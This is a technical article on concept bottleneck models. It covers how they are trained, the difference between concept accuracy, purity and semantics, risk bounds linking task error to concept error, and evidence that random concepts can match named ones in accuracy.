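# Do concept bottleneck models learn the intended concepts? Risk bounds, identifiability and empirical tests

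## What a concept bottleneck model is, and what learning the intended concepts can mean

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first scores a fixed list of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray or "blue crown" on a bird, and then computes the label from those scores alone. This lets people inspect and correct the scores behind a prediction. For example, a radiologist reviewing a grade of severe arthritis can change a concept score that looks wrong and see whether the grade changes.

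Researchers in face recognition and animal identification built models of this kind as early as 2009, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to label soon overtook them on accuracy. The current form comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who tied one layer of a modern image network to annotated concepts and lost little accuracy by it. The literature has grown quickly since then: Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) cover more than 100 related works in their survey, *What's in the Bottle?*

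The benefits depend on the concept scores meaning what their names suggest. Each score is trained to match an annotation, but a network can match annotations in more than one way.

### Two functions and three ways to fit them

Write $x$ for the input, $c=(c_1,\dots,c_k)$ for its $k$ annotated concepts and $y$ for its label. A CBM is the composition

$$\hat y = f(g(x)),$$

where the concept extractor $g$ maps the input to predicted concepts $\hat c = g(x)$ and the label head $f$ maps those to a predicted label. In the knee example of Koh and colleagues, $x$ is an X-ray, $c$ holds ten readings such as the degree of joint-space narrowing, and $y$ is the severity of osteoarthritis. In their bird example, $x$ is a photograph, $c$ holds 112 yes-or-no attributes and $y$ is the species. The extractor is a large pretrained image network. The head is small: a single linear layer for birds, a three-layer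 network for knees.

Let $L_C$ measure the error on one concept and $L_Y$ the error on the label. Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big).$$

Sequential training keeps the same extractor, freezes it, and fits the head to the extractor's predictions, mistakes included:

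$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

Joint training fits both parts at once, with a weight $\lambda>0$ on the concept loss:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary network training without concept supervision, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. Among the values that kept concept accuracy high, Koh and colleagues chose the one with the best task accuracy, which was $\lambda=1$ for knees and $\lambda=0.01$ for birds.

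Only joint training lets the label loss change the extractor. That freedom helps accuracy and is also a reason for suspicion, since joint models can predict the label better than their true concepts would allow, as Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

The test errors that Koh and colleagues report look reassuring at first. RMSE is root mean square error. Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the knee concepts are measured in units of their standard deviation.

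| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

On birds, joint training gives the best species accuracy and the best concept accuracy of the three training methods. The label loss may have helped the network recognize wings and crowns, but the way the bird concepts were annotated also allows a less favorable explanation, which is covered in the description of the data below.

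### Soft concepts, hard concepts and interventions

The label head can receive concepts in two forms. Soft concepts are continuous scores, such as a probability of 0.93 for "blue crown" or its logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid function converts into that probability. Hard concepts are the same scores rounded to 0 or 1, usually with a probability threshold of 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call the two versions fuzzy and Boolean CBMs. Rounding discards every difference between scores on the same side of the threshold. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues feed raw logits to the head, which preserves these differences.

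An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a chosen value, normally the true one, and recomputes the label. In the knee task, the true value can be substituted directly, and correcting just two concepts cut the error on the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, the head takes logits as input, and a true value of "yes" has no obvious logit. Koh and colleagues set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training data when the concept is present and to its 5th when it is absent. They also corrected related attributes together, because a person who can name the wing colour can answer every wing-colour question.

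The training scheme affects how well correcting concepts works. The independent model had slightly the highest error of the three when no knee concepts were corrected, but the lowest when all ten were, because its head had learned from true concepts. Giving the true concepts to a joint knee model with $\lambda=0.01$ slightly increased its error, evidently because its head had come to rely on values that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

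An intervention changes a predicted concept value inside the model without changing the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the predicted value for swelling can still make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate, but that doesn't show what treating the swelling would do.

### The knee and bird datasets

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows patients who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard radiographic scale, with its two lowest levels merged to leave four. The ten concepts are ordinal ratings of bone spurs, sclerosis (hardened bone) and joint-space narrowing in different parts of the knee. Radiologists rated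 each image, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values.

Some zeros in these annotations are assumptions that depend on the label. Except for joint-space narrowing, the study recorded the concepts only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset lists those concepts as zero for everyone else.

The bird data come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labeled with 312 binary attributes. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and annotators disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least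 ten species share.

The vote gives cleaner labels, but they are sometimes wrong for a particular image because females and juveniles can differ from adult males, and a branch may hide the belly. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) checked 17 of the attributes and found that only 57.5% of the image-level labels agreed with the species-level ones.

Species-level labels make every concept a function of the species. A network that recognises a Blue Jay can get all 112 concepts right by reproducing that species' labels, without separate detectors for crowns or wings. The less favourable explanation for the joint model's result on birds is that it recognised species better, which would by itself raise concept accuracy. OAI does not allow this complete shortcut, because the grade does not determine the ten readings. Most published CBM results use CUB or a similar dataset, so it matters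 for each result whether the concept labels varied within a class.

### Variants that recur in the literature

Several designs loosen the bottleneck to recover accuracy or represent uncertainty. The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues learns two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes the head an average of the two, weighting the "present" vector by the concept's predicted probability. An intervention sets that probability to 1 or 0, so the head receives only one of the vectors. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) represents each concept as a Gaussian distribution over such vectors, with a wider spread when the picture leaves the concept in doubt, for instance because the frame cuts off the tail. A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units beside the named concepts to capture information those concepts omit.

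Other designs avoid annotating the training data. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduces the post-hoc CBM, which takes a frozen pretrained network, finds a direction in its internal representation for each concept, and fits a sparse linear head to the projections on those directions. The directions come from a separate set of labelled examples or from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space. An optional residual term lets the head also use the rest of the representation. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the label-free CBM, which gets its list of concepts from the language model GPT-3 and trains each concept unit to follow CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name. No person labels any concept, so a good fit means that the units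 agree with CLIP.

### Accuracy, purity and semantics

Someone who reports that a model "has learned blue crown" may be making any of three claims.

Accuracy means that the concept score predicts the annotation on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Held-out concept accuracy tests this directly, but it needs a baseline because most attributes are absent from most birds in the CUB dataset. One model that Bader and colleagues tested scored 79.4% on CUB, yet on their edited images it behaved as if it predicted "absent" for nearly every attribute.

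Purity means that, given the true value of the concept, the score contains no further information about the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a standard CBM has no mechanism to enforce this, and builds the requirement into training. Violations are usually called leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the label from extra information about the other concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, use a practical version for concepts that are independent of one another, in which a pure unit predicts its own concept well and the others no better than chance.

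The claim of semantics is that the score means the same thing on inputs unlike the training data. A "blue crown" score should follow the colour of the crown even when the crown, the wings and the species no longer go together as they did in training. (Formal versions allow the model to reorder or relabel its concepts, provided that the head undoes the relabelling.)

Suppose an extractor has learned to recognise species but nothing finer. It scores "blue crown" at 0.98 for every Blue Jay, 0.90 for every Indigo Bunting, and less than 0.1 for every species without a blue crown. Rounded to 0 or 1, these scores match every species-level label, so accuracy is perfect. Purity fails because the label head can use the difference between 0.98 and 0.90 to distinguish the two blue-crowned species. Semantics also fails because the extractor still returns 0.98 for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

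Bader and colleagues ran the yellow-crown test. They used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of familiar species with one attribute swapped, and tested whether CBMs trained on CUB detected the new attribute. On ordinary CUB photographs, the independent and joint models scored about 96% on the attributes concerned. On the altered pictures, the independent model detected the new attribute in 40.8% of cases and the joint model in 34.3%, compared with 94.0% for human annotators. In their Blue Jay example, the model gave the altered bird exactly the same concept vector as an ordinary Blue Jay.

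They conclude that the models infer concepts from the species, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. A model that only looked up each species' attributes would still report the old attribute in almost every edited picture, while these models did so in slightly under half. Either the edit sometimes changed which species the network recognised, or the scores partly respond to the attribute itself.

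A concept score can also be pure without being semantically correct, and vice versa. Rounding the species-lookup scores to 0 and 1 removes the difference between Blue Jay and Indigo Bunting from "blue crown". The score is then pure on CUB, but it is still wrong about the yellow crown. Conversely, a score could be on the correct side of 0.5 for every crown ever photographed and still be impure because its exact value varied with wing colour. Strict purity may be an unrealistic requirement for a soft score. If a crown is half in shadow, a well-calibrated probability is nearer 0.6 than 1, so it carries information about the lighting.

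### Measures of error, information and distance

Bounds and tests for CBMs rely on five quantities. The examples use a binary concept and base-2 logarithms, so information is in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which multiply the information values by about 0.69.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Expected loss over the distribution that generates the inputs | An extractor that is wrong about "blue crown" on 3% of photographs has risk 0.03, counting each error as 1 |
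| Entropy $H(C)$ | $-\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v)$, the uncertainty about $C$ | 1 bit if half of the birds have the concept, 0.47 bits if a tenth do |
| Mutual information $I(C;\hat C)$ | $H(C)-H(C\mid\hat C)$, the uncertainty about $C$ that knowing $\hat C$ removes | If half of the birds have the concept and a yes-or-no prediction is right 90% of the time for either value, $1-0.47=0.53$ bits |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_v\lvert P(v)-Q(v)\rvert$, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event | 0.3 if the concept has probability 0.9 under $P$ and 0.6 under $Q$ |
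| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ | $\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$ | 0.33 bits for the same $P$ and $Q$, and 0.45 bits with the two exchanged |

Risk is a property of the whole distribution, and a test set only provides an estimate of it. KL divergence, unlike total variation, depends on the order of its arguments, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an event that has positive probability under $P$. It is also part of the usual concept loss, cross-entropy, whose expected value is entropy plus KL divergence. When a concept is present with probability 0.9 and the extractor outputs 0.6, the expected loss is 0.80 bits, made up of 0.47 bits of unavoidable entropy and 0.33 bits of divergence that better training could remove.

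Mutual information gives purity a number. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage about the label as

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C),$$

the uncertainty about the label that the score removes after the true concept has done its work. If Blue Jays and Indigo Buntings were the only blue-crowned birds and equally common, then knowing that a crown is blue would leave 1 bit of doubt about the species. The scores 0.98 and 0.90 remove all of it, so among those birds the leakage is 1 bit.

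Replacing the score with the whole input $X$ gives $I(Y;X\mid C)$, which measures the information about $Y$ that the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) calls a concept set complete when this quantity is close to zero, and argues that real concept sets seldom are.

Accuracy is weak evidence about semantics, and total variation shows why. If a loss lies between 0 and 1, the risk of a fixed model on a distribution $Q$ exceeds its risk on $P$ by at most the total variation distance between the two. A risk of 0.03 on photographs like those in CUB therefore guarantees a risk of at most 0.13 on a collection at distance 0.1. The training distribution never produces pictures of Blue Jays with yellow crowns, so a distribution of such pictures is at distance 1 from it, and the bound then allows any risk between 0 and 1.

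## Bounding task error from concept error

If a CBM predicts its concepts correctly, and its label head is accurate when the concepts are correct, then most of its labels should be correct. A short inequality turns this into a guarantee, which is useful for three or four well-predicted concepts but uninformative for the 112 bird attributes. Accurate labels don't guarantee accurate concepts, because a CBM can predict labels nearly as well as an ordinary network from scores that are random mixtures of the network's features.

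### Splitting the task risk in two

Take any CBM, whatever its training scheme, and write $\hat c=g(x)$ for its predicted concepts. Its task risk is $R=\mathbb E[L_Y(f(\hat c),y)]$. Now give the true concepts to the same label head. The expected loss is then the oracle risk, $R_{\text{o}}=\mathbb E[L_Y(f(c),y)]$. Adding and subtracting it gives

$$R=R_{\text{o}}+\mathbb E\big[L_Y(f(\hat c),y)-L_Y(f(c),y)\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{o}}+\mathbb E\big|L_Y(f(\hat c),y)-L_Y(f(c),y)\big|.$$

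The oracle risk is the error that would remain if the extractor predicted every concept correctly. Some of it comes from concepts that do not fully determine the label, and some from a head that predicts the label poorly from them. The last term is the additional error caused by concept mistakes.

The inequality requires the same head in both terms, which matters for joint models. For the joint knee model whose error rose slightly when given the true concepts, the oracle risk exceeds the task risk. The inequality still holds but is far from tight. For sequential and joint bird models, the oracle risk also depends on which logits one picks to represent "yes" and "no".

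Many losses obey the triangle inequality, including absolute error and the 0-1 loss, which counts each wrong label as 1. For these losses,

$$R\le R_{\text{o}}+\mathbb E\big[L_Y(f(\hat c),f(c))\big].$$

With the 0-1 loss, the last term is how often the head's output differs between predicted and true concepts. Estimating it requires images with concept annotations, but not task labels.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in the same way for language models that write out intermediate steps before an answer. One term is the error of the final step when all earlier steps are correct, and the other is the error added by following a wrong path.

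Bounds that start from a finite training set need a further term for the gap between the sample and the whole data distribution.

### Soft concepts: the slope of the head

When concepts are continuous scores, a small concept error should cause a small label error, provided that the head is not too steep. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two concept vectors:

$$\big|L_Y(f(a),y)-L_Y(f(b),y)\big|\le K\lVert a-b\rVert\quad\text{for all }a,b,y.$$

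The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, and the task risk is then

$$R\le R_{\text{o}}+K\,\mathbb E\lVert\hat c-c\rVert.$$

For a linear head with weights $w_j$ and absolute error as the loss, we can replace the last term with $\sum_j|w_j|\,\mathbb E|\hat c_j-c_j|$, which keeps the concepts separate. A concept with a small weight may then have a large error without adding much to the task error.

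Root mean square error also obeys the triangle inequality, so the bound can be tried on the knee results. The independent model had an average concept error of 0.529 standard deviations over ten concepts. Suppose its head were linear with a weight of 0.1 on each concept (the real head was a small neural network). Concept errors could then increase the grade error by at most 0.53 over the oracle error. That is more than the model's total error of 0.435, so the bound would be valid but of little use. It allows for the worst case, in which all ten errors push the grade in the same direction. Independent errors of equal size, with mean zero, would largely cancel and contribute only about 0.17.

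A steep head can turn concept errors into large label errors, however small the concept errors are. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for chains of reasoning steps. If the loss, the model or the rule linking the steps lacks stability, the loss from a wrong path can be arbitrarily large, even for a model that is uniformly close to the truth. The 0-1 loss always has this problem, because the predicted label jumps at a decision boundary, so no finite $K$ exists. The Lipschitz form therefore suits regression and smooth losses. For a binary label and a linear head that outputs a logit, for instance, cross-entropy in natural-log units changes by at most 1 per unit of logit, so the length of the weight vector serves as $K$.

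Distance also penalises calibrated uncertainty. If a concept is present with probability 0.9 and the extractor outputs 0.9, the expected distance from the true value is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. If the score is rounded to 1, it is wrong only 10% of the time.

### Hard concepts: adding up the error rates

For rounded concepts the argument is simpler. Let the loss lie between 0 and $B$. On an example where every predicted concept is right, the head receives the same input as it would from the oracle, so the two losses are equal. On any other example they differ by at most $B$. Hence

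$$R\le R_{\text{o}}+B\,P(\hat c\ne c)\le R_{\text{o}}+B\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(\hat c_j\ne c_j).$$

The second step uses the union bound, so the chance that at least one concept is wrong is at most the sum of each concept's chance of being wrong.

Suppose a model predicts three concepts and gets them wrong on 2%, 3% and 5% of images, respectively, and its head mislabels 4% of images when given the true concepts. With the 0-1 loss, $B=1$, so the task error is at most $4+2+3+5=14\%$. To reach 14%, the concept mistakes would have to fall on different images, and each would have to turn a correct label into a wrong one. If the mistakes were independent, 9.7% of images would have at least one, and the bound would be 13.7%. If they overlapped as much as possible, only 5% of images would have any, and the bound would be 9%.

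The inequality can also set a target for concept error before training. To guarantee a task error of at most 10% with the same 4% oracle error, the average error per concept can be at most 2% with three concepts, or about 0.05% with 112.

No CUB model comes near that. At 97% accuracy per concept, the error rates of 112 concepts sum to 3.36, so the bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Even if the mistakes were independent, all 112 concepts would be right on only $0.97^{112}\approx3.3\%$ of photographs.

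Real models do much better than these figures suggest. The independent bird model of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of attributes wrong. If those errors were independent of one another, about 2% of photographs would have every attribute right, yet the model named the species correctly 76% of the time.

One likely reason is that the mistakes cluster. If an extractor recognised the species correctly on 76% of photographs and otherwise copied the attributes of a different species, getting 16 of the 112 wrong, its average concept error would also be 3.4%, but $P(\hat c\ne c)$ would be only 24%. We should expect this kind of clustering on CUB because its concept labels are a function of the species.

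Redundancy among concepts is another reason the label can be correct when some concepts are wrong. In a linear head, a wrong value for concept $j$ changes the score lead of species $a$ over species $b$ by $|w_{aj}-w_{bj}|$. The predicted label stays the same unless the combined changes exceed the lead, so the model can still classify a well-separated species correctly with several concepts wrong.

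Average concept accuracy doesn't measure either of these things. With annotated test images, one can directly measure $P(\hat c\ne c)$, the share of images with at least one wrong concept, or, better still, the share on which the head's prediction changes when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. Both are more informative than a sum greater than 1.

### What a sparse label head changes

Most of a sparse head's weights are zero, so the sum has fewer terms. If a head for classifying whether a bird is a Blue Jay has nonzero weights on only five of 112 concepts, mistakes on the other 107 cannot affect the answer. If the model predicts each of the five with 97% accuracy, their errors add at most 15 percentage points to the oracle error.

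The gain is smaller when the head has to choose among 200 species. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, measure sparsity by the number of effective concepts,

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[W_{ij}\ne0],$$

which is the average number of nonzero weights per class in a head with weight matrix $W$ and $C$ classes. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a person can check every concept behind a class score. But the predicted species is the one with the highest score, and that depends on every concept that any species uses. With five weights for each of 200 species there are 1,000 nonzero weights in all, more than enough to involve all 112 attributes. The sum for the predicted label may therefore still be 3.36. Sparsity does give a guarantee for pairs of species. Whether Blue Jay scores higher than Indigo Bunting depends on at most ten concepts,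 and at least one of those is wrong on at most 30% of images.

Showing the five largest weights of a dense head is not a substitute for training a sparse one. Srivastava and colleagues took CUB models with no sparsity limit and deleted all but the five largest weights per species. This changed 49% of predictions in the label-free CBM, and 81% and 98% in two other designs. In their own model, trained with an NEC of 5, it changed 0.12%.

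### Comparing distributions instead of counting mistakes

Counting mistakes can overstate their cost, since some of them cancel. The loss $L_Y(f(c),y)$ depends only on the concepts and the label, and its averages under two distributions of that pair differ by at most $B$ times their total variation distance. This gives a third form of the inequality:

$$R\le R_{\text{o}}+B\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_{\hat c,y},P_{c,y}\big).$$

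This bound is never weaker than the one with $P(\hat c\ne c)$, because the pairs $(\hat c,y)$ and $(c,y)$ are identical whenever the predicted concepts are correct. It can be much stronger. For example, if a single-concept extractor wrongly reports black wings as often as it misses them within each species, the joint distribution of wing score and species is the same as it would be without mistakes, so the task risk equals the oracle risk.

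Total variation is hard to estimate for many concepts, while training usually minimises cross-entropy, which contains a KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality links the two. With KL in bits,

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln2}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}\approx0.59\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\le R_{\text{o}}+0.59\,B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_{c,y}\,\|\,P_{\hat c,y})}.$$

In natural-log units, the first bound is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the earlier example of a concept with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.34, and the true distance is 0.30. When the KL divergence is above about 2.9 bits, the bound exceeds 1.

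The square root makes the bound loose when the divergence is small, but if the concepts are rounded, cross-entropy gives a tighter bound on task error. An extractor that rounds at 0.5 makes a mistake only when it gave the true value a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that prediction is at least one bit. The error rate of a concept is therefore at most its average cross-entropy in bits. For example, if three concepts have average losses of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 bits, their error rates are at most 2%, 3% and 5%, and together they add at most 10 points to the oracle error.

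For comparison, suppose every image has one correct set of concepts and the extractor samples hard concepts from its predicted probabilities. The same three losses then limit the KL divergence to 0.10 bits, and Pinsker's inequality adds 19 points.

### Why matching the concept frequencies is not enough

The divergence in the third form compares concepts together with labels, and it would be useless if it left out the label. Suppose a concept is present in half of all images, the label equals the concept, and the head copies its input. The oracle risk is then zero. Now suppose the extractor reports "present" exactly when the concept is absent.

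The predicted concept is still present half of the time, so the total variation distance between the distributions of $\hat c$ and $c$ is zero, even though every predicted concept and label is wrong. The distance between the joint distributions is 1, because true pairs are always $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ and predicted pairs are always $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. So if a model predicts black wings on 30% of test photographs and annotators also mark them on 30%, that is no evidence that the two sets of photographs are the same.

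Including the label in the comparison of distributions makes the bound on task error hold, but a match does not show that the extractor has learned the concept. If the extractor is still swapped and the label is a coin toss independent of the concept, $(\hat c,y)$ and $(c,y)$ have the same distribution. The task risk then equals the oracle risk for any head, even though the predicted concept is wrong on every image.

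Detecting this requires comparing the concepts image by image, that is, conditionally on $x$. For an extractor that gives one hard answer per image, the average of $\mathrm{TV}(P_{\hat c\mid x},P_{c\mid x})$ over images is exactly $P(\hat c\ne c)$. This equality can fail for an extractor that draws its answers at random. On blurred photographs where the crown is blue half of the time, such an extractor could report blue half of the time and have a conditional distance of zero, yet still be wrong on half of the photographs.

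### What separate concept predictors leave out

Most CBMs predict each concept separately, so they can miss dependence between concepts. Suppose the crown and nape of a bird in a blurred photograph are in shadow. Each is black with probability one half, and they always match. Two separate predictors can do no better than assign 0.5 to each. Treating these predictions as independent gives a probability of one quarter to a black crown with a pale nape, which never occurs.

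The chain rule for KL divergence puts a number on this. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, use it to analyse small text classifiers that learn concepts and labels from a large language model. Let $p$ be the true distribution and $q$ the model's. For each input,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c,y\mid x)\,\|\,q(c,y\mid x)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,q(c\mid x)\big)+\mathbb E_{p(c\mid x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,q(y\mid x,c)\big).$$

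The first term on the right is the error on the concepts, and the second is the error on the label once the concepts are known. If the model predicts concepts separately, then $q(c\mid x)=\prod_j q_j(c_j\mid x)$ and the concept term splits again:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,q(c\mid x)\big)=\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c_j\mid x)\,\|\,q_j(c_j\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{TC}(c\mid x),$$

$$\mathrm{TC}(c\mid x)=\sum_jH(c_j\mid x)-H(c\mid x),$$

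with all entropies taken at the given $x$. Better training can bring the sum over $j$ down to zero. The remainder, the conditional total correlation, does not depend on the model. For the shadowed bird, each concept has 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 1 bit as well, so the cost is 1 bit.

Concepts that are correlated across a dataset may have no conditional total correlation. Blue crowns and blue wings often occur together, but if a photograph shows both clearly, no uncertainty remains and the loss for that photograph is zero. The loss arises only when the input leaves several concepts uncertain at once.

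A model can avoid it by predicting some concepts from others. Yu and Zhao's classifier does this using a dependency graph proposed by the language model. If the true distribution follows the graph, the best such classifier beats the best separate predictors on the joint loss $-\log q(c,y\mid x)$ by exactly the average conditional total correlation.

The separate-predictor model in their theorem has a looser bottleneck than $f(g(x))$, because its label predictor takes the input as well as the concepts. If the head takes only concepts, the label term cannot fall to zero either. Its minimum is $I(Y;X\mid C)$, the information about the label that the concepts leave out. The best CBM of the strict kind therefore has an excess joint loss of

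$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{TC}(c\mid x)\big]+I(Y;X\mid C),$$

made up of one cost for separate prediction and another for an incomplete set of concepts.

None of this implies lower label accuracy. Yu and Zhao point out that a flexible enough network can match the true label probabilities without modelling the concepts. In their experiments, however, the graph model had the highest accuracy on all eight text benchmarks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 68.4%, against 65.7% for separate concept predictors and 63.2% for a network without the concept structure. On news topics, the three scores were within 1.3 points of each other. Yu and Zhao attribute the gaps, which the theorem does not predict, to limited data and model size, where a correct structure helps learning.

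### Low task error with wrong concepts

All three forms of the inequality limit task error when concept error is small, but small task error does not imply small concept error. If the head has zero weight on a concept, that concept can be wrong on every image without affecting any label.

Bird and knee models show that, in practice too, a network can match a CBM on the task but do worse on the concepts. Koh and colleagues fitted linear predictors of the concepts to the internal features of ordinary networks. The ordinary bird network named species more accurately than the independent CBM, but the concepts predicted from its features were wrong 9.3% of the time, against 3.4% for the CBM. On knees, the ordinary network's grade error was almost the same as the CBM's, but its concept error was 0.680 against 0.529. The ordinary networks' features may hold the concepts in a form that a linear predictor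 cannot extract, so these results only measure how well the concepts can be read linearly.

Random concepts make the case much more strongly. Let a frozen network turn each image into a vector $z$ of $d$ features. Replace the trained concept layer by a $k\times d$ matrix $W_c$ of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, so that each "concept" is a random mixture of features. Srivastava and colleagues ask how well a linear head on these $k$ scores can imitate a linear function $w^\top z+b$ of the original features, such as the score for one class. If $z$ varies in every direction and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, the expected squared error of the best such head satisfies

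$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad(k<d),\qquad E(k)=0\quad(k\ge d).$$

The proof uses the fact that a linear head on the random scores can produce exactly those functions whose weight vector lies in the space spanned by the rows of $W_c$. This is a random $k$-dimensional space, so on average it captures a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The head misses the remaining $1-k/d$, and the resulting error is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared length it misses. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the rows span the whole space and this error is zero.

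With 512 features, using 112 random concepts reduces the bound to 78% of its original value, and using 512 reduces it to zero. The theorem bounds the error in a class score, but the predicted label depends only on which score is highest, so label accuracy can be high even when $k$ is well below $d$.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that fewer random concepts can be enough for an exact copy. They make three assumptions:

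- The feature vectors $a$ of all images lie in an $m$-dimensional linear subspace, so $a=Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ with orthonormal columns and some shorter vector $z$.
- The network's own classifier is linear up to the final softmax, so it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wa)$.
- The concept scores are $s=\sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random normal matrix with $K\ge m$ rows and $\sigma$ is an invertible function.

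Undoing $\sigma$ gives $\sigma^{-1}(s)=PUz$. The matrix $PU$ has $K$ rows and $m$ columns, and since $P$ is random, its columns are linearly independent with probability 1. Its pseudoinverse $(PU)^{+}$ therefore recovers $z$, and multiplying by $U$ recovers the features:

$$a=U(PU)^{+}\sigma^{-1}(s).$$

A head that performs this calculation and then applies $W$ reproduces the original prediction on every image. If $\sigma$ is the identity, the head is a single matrix, $WU(PU)^{+}$, so an ordinary linear head can represent it. If the 2,048 features lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 random scores would be enough.

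Real features do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, but there is evidence that they stay close to a curved surface of low dimension. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result about random projections. The number of random scores needed to approximately preserve all distances grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface and only logarithmically with the number of features. The head may then have to be nonlinear, and the argument shows that a suitable head exists but not that training will find it.

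The proof does not cover hard concepts, because rounding is not invertible. That alone does not make them safe, since eight binary units have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code.

### Random and named concepts compared

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested random concepts on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They multiplied the features of a frozen CLIP image network by random vectors of length 1 and trained only a linear head, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. For comparison, they built post-hoc CBMs with named concepts from three sources: Broden, a set of images annotated with objects, parts and textures; ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge; and the language model GPT-3.5.

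As the number of random concepts grew, task accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the features from the scores fell. CBMs with named concepts did only marginally better than CBMs with the same number of random concepts. The pattern was the same on CUB and on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100.

This does not show that the named concepts were meaningless, because a CBM with perfect concepts could have the same task accuracy as one with random concepts.

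A strict limit on the head does separate them in most settings. Srivastava and colleagues compared task accuracy at an average of five concepts per class. Their VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from an object detector that searches each image for things named in text.

| Dataset and frozen network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
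| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

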